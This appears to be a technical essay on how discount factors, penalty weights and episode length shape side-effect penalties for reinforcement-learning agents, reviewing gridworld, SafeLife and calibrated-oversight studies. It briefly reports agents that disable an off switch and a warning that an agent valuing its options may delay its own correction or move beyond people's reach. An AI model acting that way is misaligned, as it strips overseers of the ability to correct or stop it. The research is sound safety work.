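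The experiments gave conflicting results on whether an agent disables the off switch when its penalty uses the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, and suggested that this was because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' study, the agent using the starting-state version of AUP disabled the switch.

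The penalty weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight λ of 0.67, and their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights β for each penalty, with values up to 300. In the off-switch gridworld, the best outcome is for the agent not to finish its task. A search for the best performance can therefore select a β so high that the agent does nothing, which counts as a pass.

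### How tuning can hide the effect of a discount

The choice of β also affects the other comparisons, because a discount factor often changes the size of a penalty without changing which plans incur it, and a different β can offset that change.

Suppose an action causes a permanent deviation at the first of 20 steps. With a task discount of 0.99, the inaction baseline penalizes the deviation at every step, and the total is about 18 times the single penalty under the stepwise baseline. Neighbouring penalty weights in Krakovna and colleagues' search differ by a factor of about 3, so moving two or three values down the list cancels most of that difference. A reachability discount that lowers the penalty for a lost option by 10 percent has a smaller effect than moving down by one value.

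Equal scores after tuning therefore show only that each penalty works at some β, not that one β works at both discounts or that a designer who picks β in advance would get the same behaviour. The range of β over which an agent behaves well would be more informative than the best score. DeepMind's code can plot results for different values of β under a single penalty, so other researchers could compare these ranges.

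Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden performance function to choose β. This function records whether the agent broke the vase or took the sushi, which a designer usually has no function to measure. A designer who could write one down for a real environment could add it to the reward and would not need a general penalty. In the later future-task experiments, the researchers chose β using only the task reward, which a designer can observe.

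The failures in Vase and Sushi, such as putting the vase back when moving is free, are the most reliable results of the 2019 study. They occur at every positive β, so tuning β can't remove them.

### How short episodes limit the results

Over a 20-step episode, a discount factor of 0.996 reduces the weight of an event to 0.92, and a factor of 0.99 reduces it to 0.82. Episodes in these gridworlds are too short for the two factors to weight any effect very differently, and this holds for all four discounts.

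The delays in the gridworlds were short. In Correction, the shutdown that separates the two futures comes after two steps, when a discount factor of 0.996 still gives it a weight of about 0.99. A cutoff nine steps ahead would also include it. The choice of discount or cutoff matters much more for a harm 200 steps away, but the gridworlds contain no such case. They therefore can't show which discount a designer should choose for slow harms, or whether a fixed cutoff can adequately replace a discounted sum.

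Discounted rollouts have even less support than the episode length suggests. Krakovna and colleagues used them in Sushi, Vase and Box, none of which requires them. In Box, the damage is permanent as soon as the box is in the corner, and in Sushi and Vase, the stepwise agent gains nothing by causing a delayed harm. The off switch case does require rollouts, but Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for it.

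The paper's code includes a stepwise baseline without rollouts, but the paper reports no results for it, so readers can't tell from the scores what the rollouts contributed. Agents do well in Sushi and Vase with almost no penalty, so these gridworlds probably wouldn't have exposed a serious mistake in the rollout formula, such as the extra factor of 1 − γ in the printed recursion.

Turner and colleagues tested rollouts where they matter, but with a fixed cutoff and no rollout discount. Neither study tests whether a discounted rollout deters an agent from a delayed harm it would otherwise cause. They also don't test the delayed effects, such as the open door, that Krakovna and colleagues later argued rollouts miss.

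A suitable test could use the same conveyor belt at several lengths, such as 5, 50 and 500 steps, and let the agent save time by leaving a vase on it. The researchers would keep β fixed and change one discount at a time. They would also need longer episodes, or a final score that includes what happens after the agent has finished.

### Perfect models and unfinished learning

In both studies, the agents that looked ahead had perfect models. This matters more for slow harms than for the quick ones in the experiments, because errors accumulate over longer rollouts. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and that errors are independent. Its chance of predicting nine steps without a mistake is 99 percent. To cover 99 percent of the weight, a rollout must reach 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,150 steps at γ = 0.996, and the chance of making no mistakes falls to 63 percent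 and 32 percent respectively. Some mistakes would not affect the penalty, but success over nine error-free steps is weak evidence about rollouts of hundreds of steps.

Agents that learned their values by trial and error could also pass a test because they had not finished learning. The notes on Turner's code, also titled *Attainable Utility Preservation*, describe a larger gridworld that combines the conveyor belt with the sushi. An agent with the starting-state baseline should interfere there, but it starts to do so only once its auxiliary values converge. That takes more than the default 4,000 episodes, so this faulty penalty would have appeared safe after the usual training.

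The risk is greatest at discount factors near 1, where learning takes longest. If an agent at 0.999 causes no side effects after 4,000 episodes, the penalty may be working, or the agent may not yet have learned the values that would lead it to cause them. The mixed result for attainable utility in Vase is uncertain for the same reason.

### Evidence from larger environments

The gridworlds in Turner's code are at most ten squares wide and ten high. In much larger environments based on the Game of Life, Turner and colleagues found that AUP with one random auxiliary reward completed the task and avoided many side effects, with modestly lower performance. These agents used a one-step penalty without rollouts. So the penalty can work in a complex world, but the lower discount factor of 0.97 gives an effect 200 steps away a weight of only 0.002.

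Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a separate experiment, also in SafeLife, that varied the agent's discount factor and the weight of a side-effect penalty. In the navigation task, where the agent has to find an exit, the discount factor affected the overall score only weakly, and much less than the penalty weight did. The experimenters had thought a higher discount factor might help the agent find more distant exits. Larger penalty weights tended to reduce side effects, but no weight made the agents reliably safe.

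## What could justify one discount rate over another?

A discount factor can represent the chance that the agent's task ends at each step, the expected wait until designers correct its objective, the actual value lost through delay, or the limit of what the agent can learn. Each interpretation supports a different value for the discount factor. The interpretations also differ in how they treat harms that occur after the agent has finished, such as a vase falling once the robot is back on its charger.

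### The chance that the task ends

In their future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues assume that the current task ends with probability 1−γ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. The chance that the task is still running after k steps is therefore γᵏ, and at γ = 0.99 the task lasts 100 steps on average.

The chance that the task has already ended is a good reason to discount the task reward, because the agent can't collect any more of it after that, but it is a poor reason to discount harm. Suppose a vase will break in 69 steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty at that step has half its full weight, and the missing half represents the cases in which the robot has already finished. But the vase breaks in those cases too, so its owner still loses it.

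The future-task method corrects for this by giving the agent's remaining options their full weight when the task ends, but it assumes the next task begins immediately. If the robot could still lift the vase off a moving belt, the vase counts as almost safe, even though the robot may stand idle for a day between tasks.

The experiments don't follow this reading closely. The discount factors would imply an average task length of 100 steps for the exact agents and 20 for the approximate agents, although both faced the same tasks.

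### The wait for a correction

AUP had a different motivation. Turner describes reward design as a game played in rounds, in which designers write a reward function, watch the agent make mistakes, and correct it. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the meantime, the correction comes too late to help.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, modeled this as a game between a human and an assistant. Both see the whole state of the environment, but only the human knows the true reward function R. The assistant knows a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At a random step T, the human reveals R in full. The assistant learns nothing about R before then, and its actions don't affect T.

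Once R is revealed, the assistant should follow the best policy for it. The open question is how the assistant should behave until then. Turner and colleagues compare the waiting assistant to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

Their main result is that a policy for the waiting period is worth

E[ R̄(s₀) + γ·R̄(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·R̄(s_T₋₁) + γᵀ·V̄(s_T) ]

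Here R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible reward functions R, and V̄(s) is the average of the best value obtainable from s under each of them. The assistant therefore has to balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue many possible objectives later. If the human reveals R immediately, there is no waiting period, so all policies for it are equally good. As the expected wait grows without limit, γᵀ shrinks toward 0 and the best the assistant can do is maximize R̄.

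### How the timing sets the weight on options

If designers know only the average wait, Turner and colleagues recommend a constant chance p of revelation at each step, with p equal to 1 divided by the average wait. This distribution assumes the least beyond the average itself. It also makes the problem easier to solve, because the expected remaining wait never changes and the assistant can act on the current state alone. The best policy is then the one that maximizes the reward

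R̄(s) + p/(1−p) · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. The next table shows what follows for γ = 0.996. Its last column gives the average of γᵀ, which is the weight in today's decision of a permanent reduction in V̄.

| Average wait | Weight on options at each step | Discount factor during the wait | Weight of a permanent reduction in V̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.111 | 0.896 | 0.96 |
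| 100 steps | 0.010 | 0.986 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

The original AUP agents used the same discount factor for the task and the auxiliary goals, but this result separates the two. The assistant discounts by γ when it evaluates its later options and by (1−p)γ when it plans its actions during the waiting period. The auxiliary discount factor should therefore be higher than the task discount factor, and the gap should be widest when designers expect to correct the agent soon. Turner and colleagues regard the future-task method as approximately a special case of their game where each possible objective is to reach one particular state.

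The result also changes what the penalty weight means. Lindner and colleagues quote the view that this weight expresses how wrong the designer suspects the reward to be. In the game, the distribution over reward functions includes that suspicion, and the weight p/(1−p) depends only on timing.

### What the game implies for delayed harms

Suppose that the human will reveal R at a known step T, and that all states have the same average reward until then. An unavoidable harm at step k permanently lowers the reward the assistant could earn after T. The loss starts at k or T, whichever is later, so its weight is γ raised to that step. Delaying the harm therefore lowers its weight only if the harm then arrives after T. At γ = 0.996 and T = 100, a harm at step 10 and a harm at step 100 both have a weight of 0.67, while a harm at step 300 has a weight of 0.30.

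The game also gives a reason to use optimal values, under which a vase on a belt counts as safe if the agent could still rescue it. If the true objective assigns value to the vase, the corrected assistant will rescue it. This reasoning requires the assistant to still be running, because if its owner has switched it off, V̄ includes a rescue that nobody carries out.

The result also assumes that the agent can't affect T, so it doesn't cover an agent that delays its own correction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that values its options may do this, or may move so far away that people can no longer easily reach it.

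The game also doesn't remove interference. Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution as a penalty relative to an inaction baseline, but the agent can't influence the baseline's value, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. If enough of the possible objectives involve sushi, the assistant still has a reason to take the customer's dish. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to the game.

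The experiments tested whether AUP does well by the game's standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, Options and Damage. The agents pursued their ordinary task for 10 steps, and their score then included the best value obtainable under a true objective they had never seen.

| True objective | AUP's lead in Options | AUP's lead in Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
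| 1,000 random objectives, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

AUP's lead is over an agent with no penalty. For scale, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250 when γ is 0.996, the value used throughout the test. AUP did better on 78 percent of the random objectives in Options but on only 49 percent in Damage, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. Because γ never varied and the correction always came at step 10, the test doesn't show how either one affects the best behaviour.

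### The cost of delay

Some rewards lose value with time, such as a hot meal that arrives late. For most harms, the loss is tiny over the periods that concern a robot. An interest rate of 3 percent a year halves the present value of a sum in about 23 years. For a robot that acts once per second, that rate corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999999999 per step. A factor of 0.99 would mean that a vase that breaks in 69 seconds matters half as much as one that breaks now, and the robot's owner would be unlikely to agree.

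On this reading, a harm that arrives after the agent has finished counts almost in full unless it is years away. A designer who wants the agent to hurry can subtract a small amount of reward for every step, as the Box gridworld does, and keep the discount factor close to 1.

### What the agent can learn

A designer may also choose a lower discount factor because the agent can't learn reliable values at a higher one. The best factor for Options in the original AUP study, about 0.996, probably reflects this limit.

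A high discount factor also magnifies errors. If every update adds an error of up to ε, the stored value can be wrong by as much as

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

An error of ε per step can accumulate to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at 0.999. The penalty for a permanent loss of c per step grows by the same factor, so it remains detectable. The penalty for a five-step loss never exceeds 5c, so as γ rises it can become too small to distinguish from the errors.

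A designer may have reason to lower γ so that the agent can learn, but leaving distant harms out of the calculation doesn't make them less bad. Something else then has to deal with the harms beyond the agent's horizon, such as a specific penalty or a person who checks the results.

### The length of a time step

A discount factor has no meaning until the designer says how long a step lasts. If a step takes Δ seconds and an effect should lose half its weight in h seconds, then

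γ = 2^(−Δ/h)

At γ = 0.99 and one step per second, the half-life is 69 seconds. If a programmer splits each step into ten and keeps γ at 0.99, the half-life falls to 6.9 seconds. To keep it at 69 seconds, γ has to rise to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

The penalty for movement changes as well. In the open grid used earlier, one step away from an auxiliary goal lowers its value by 1−γ, which is 1 percent at γ = 0.99. Splitting that step into ten smaller ones still lowers the value by 1 percent if γ rises to 0.999, but by nearly 10 percent if γ stays at 0.99.

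If each time step is made ten times shorter and γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 to match, other settings have to change too. An average wait of 100 steps for a correction becomes 1,000, so p, the chance of a correction at each step, falls from 0.01 to 0.001. An inaction rollout needs about 4,600 no-ops instead of 460 to cover 99 percent of the discount weight. Auxiliary rewards per step must be ten times smaller, or an unscaled AUP penalty for a permanent loss will be ten times as large. Published discount factors are hard to compare between environments because a step in one may involve far more activity than a step in another.

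### Choosing a rate from the longest delay

A designer can choose γ based on the most delayed harm that should still count. If a harm K steps away must keep a weight of at least w, γ must be at least w^(1/K).

Suppose a cleaning robot acts once per second and might knock a tap open with its arm. The sink would overflow 20 minutes later, after the robot has finished. The delay K is therefore 1,200 steps. If the designer wants the harm to keep at least half its weight, then w = 0.5 and γ must be at least 0.5^(1/1200), or about 0.99942. This minimum applies to the rollout discount because the robot could still close the tap. For a harm that nobody could prevent, the same calculation would give the minimum for the auxiliary discount.

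The next table compares this factor with lower ones. The third column shows the weight of blocking a doorway for ten seconds. The last column shows how many updates it takes, in the simplest case, for a learned value to come within 1 percent of its final level. The same number of no-ops carries 99 percent of a rollout's weight.

| Discount factor | Overflow in 20 minutes | Ten-second blockage | Updates or no-ops needed |
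|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000006 | 0.096 | 460 |
| 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 1,150 |
| 0.99847 | 0.16 | 0.015 | 3,000 |
| 0.99942 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 8,000 |

If the designer's model is accurate for only 3,000 steps, the highest usable factor is about 0.99847, and the overflow keeps a weight of 0.16. The designer could use a coarser time step. If the model predicts five seconds at a time, the overflow is 240 steps away, the required factor is 0.9971, and the model needs to be accurate for only about 1,600 steps, but it then misses anything that happens within those five seconds. The designer could also add a specific penalty for open taps and accept a shorter horizon for everything else.

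The simulation must also continue past the end of the robot's task. If it stops when the robot reaches its charger, the overflow has no weight at any discount factor.

### The discount in SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a set of environments based on the Game of Life, as a benchmark for work on side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues applied it to SafeLife the next year. They used a discount factor of 0.97 for every agent, including those without a penalty, and wrote that their settings generally follow SafeLife's defaults.

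A discount factor of 0.97 halves the weight of future rewards about every 23 steps. In one task, the AUP agent's episodes averaged about 780 steps. The side-effect score compares the green cell patterns at the end of an episode with those that would have existed without the agent, so it includes damage that took hundreds of steps to develop. Even so, AUP caused only 63 percent as many side effects as an agent without a penalty in that task, and 39 percent as many in a task with randomly appearing cells.

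A short horizon may have been enough because much of the damage starts with an immediate loss. When the agent destroys part of a pattern, the agent's auxiliary value can change at once, whatever happens to the rest of the pattern later. The experiment can't confirm this, because Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight, the number of auxiliary rewards, the number of training environments and the size of the encoding, but not the discount. The score also doesn't count anything that happens after the episode ends.

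### Scores in place of value functions

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary Q-values with any functions that give an action a score. Their agent chooses the action a with the highest

U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where U is the agent's own score, the qᵢ are scores from separate overseers, and a₀ is a cautious default such as a no-op. After each action, the program updates the penalty weight:

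λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after harmful actions and falls after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm is at most α if the default is always harmless and every other action changes at least one overseer's score.

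This method doesn't require the scores to reflect delayed effects. A Q-value has a horizon set by its discount factor, but a language model's rating reflects only the consequences the model takes into account. In one experiment, five language models rated actions in text-based adventure games for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The experiment measured harm by counting the avoidable ethical violations in the chosen action itself. A choice that causes trouble 50 steps later could therefore have a low penalty and no recorded harm, unless an overseer's rating accounted for the trouble.

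Overman and Bayati use auxiliary Q-values in a gridworld where an agent must avoid harming wildlife whose numbers change with the seasons. They calculate these values at a single discount factor, 0.99, and compare a fixed penalty weight with a calibrated one. The harm occurs as soon as the agent enters an occupied square. Neither this comparison nor the SafeLife study varied the auxiliary discount by itself.

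The method allows for harm that people report late. If every report arrives within D steps, the limit on average harm after t + 1 steps rises by D/(t+1). For D = 200, the increase is 0.2 after 1,000 steps and 0.02 after 10,000. A harm reported within this period counts in full, so D is a cutoff rather than a discount. But someone has to trace each harm to the action that caused it. If the sink overflows while the robot is idle and the program records the harm against the default action, the no-op, that action no longer counts as harmless and the proof doesn't apply.

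Adjusting the penalty weight λ can't make up for a poorly chosen discount. Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed to prevent all harmful actions is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in U that any action has over the default, and κ is the smallest penalty for a harmful action. If the penalties come from discounted values, κ can shrink by a factor of γᵏ when a harm is k steps away. For a harm 200 steps away, B/κ can be 7.5 times as high at γ = 0.99, and about 440 times as high at 0.97. Such a large weight would also multiply the penalty for every ordinary movement, so the agent might stop acting altogether before the weight was high enough to prevent the distant harm.
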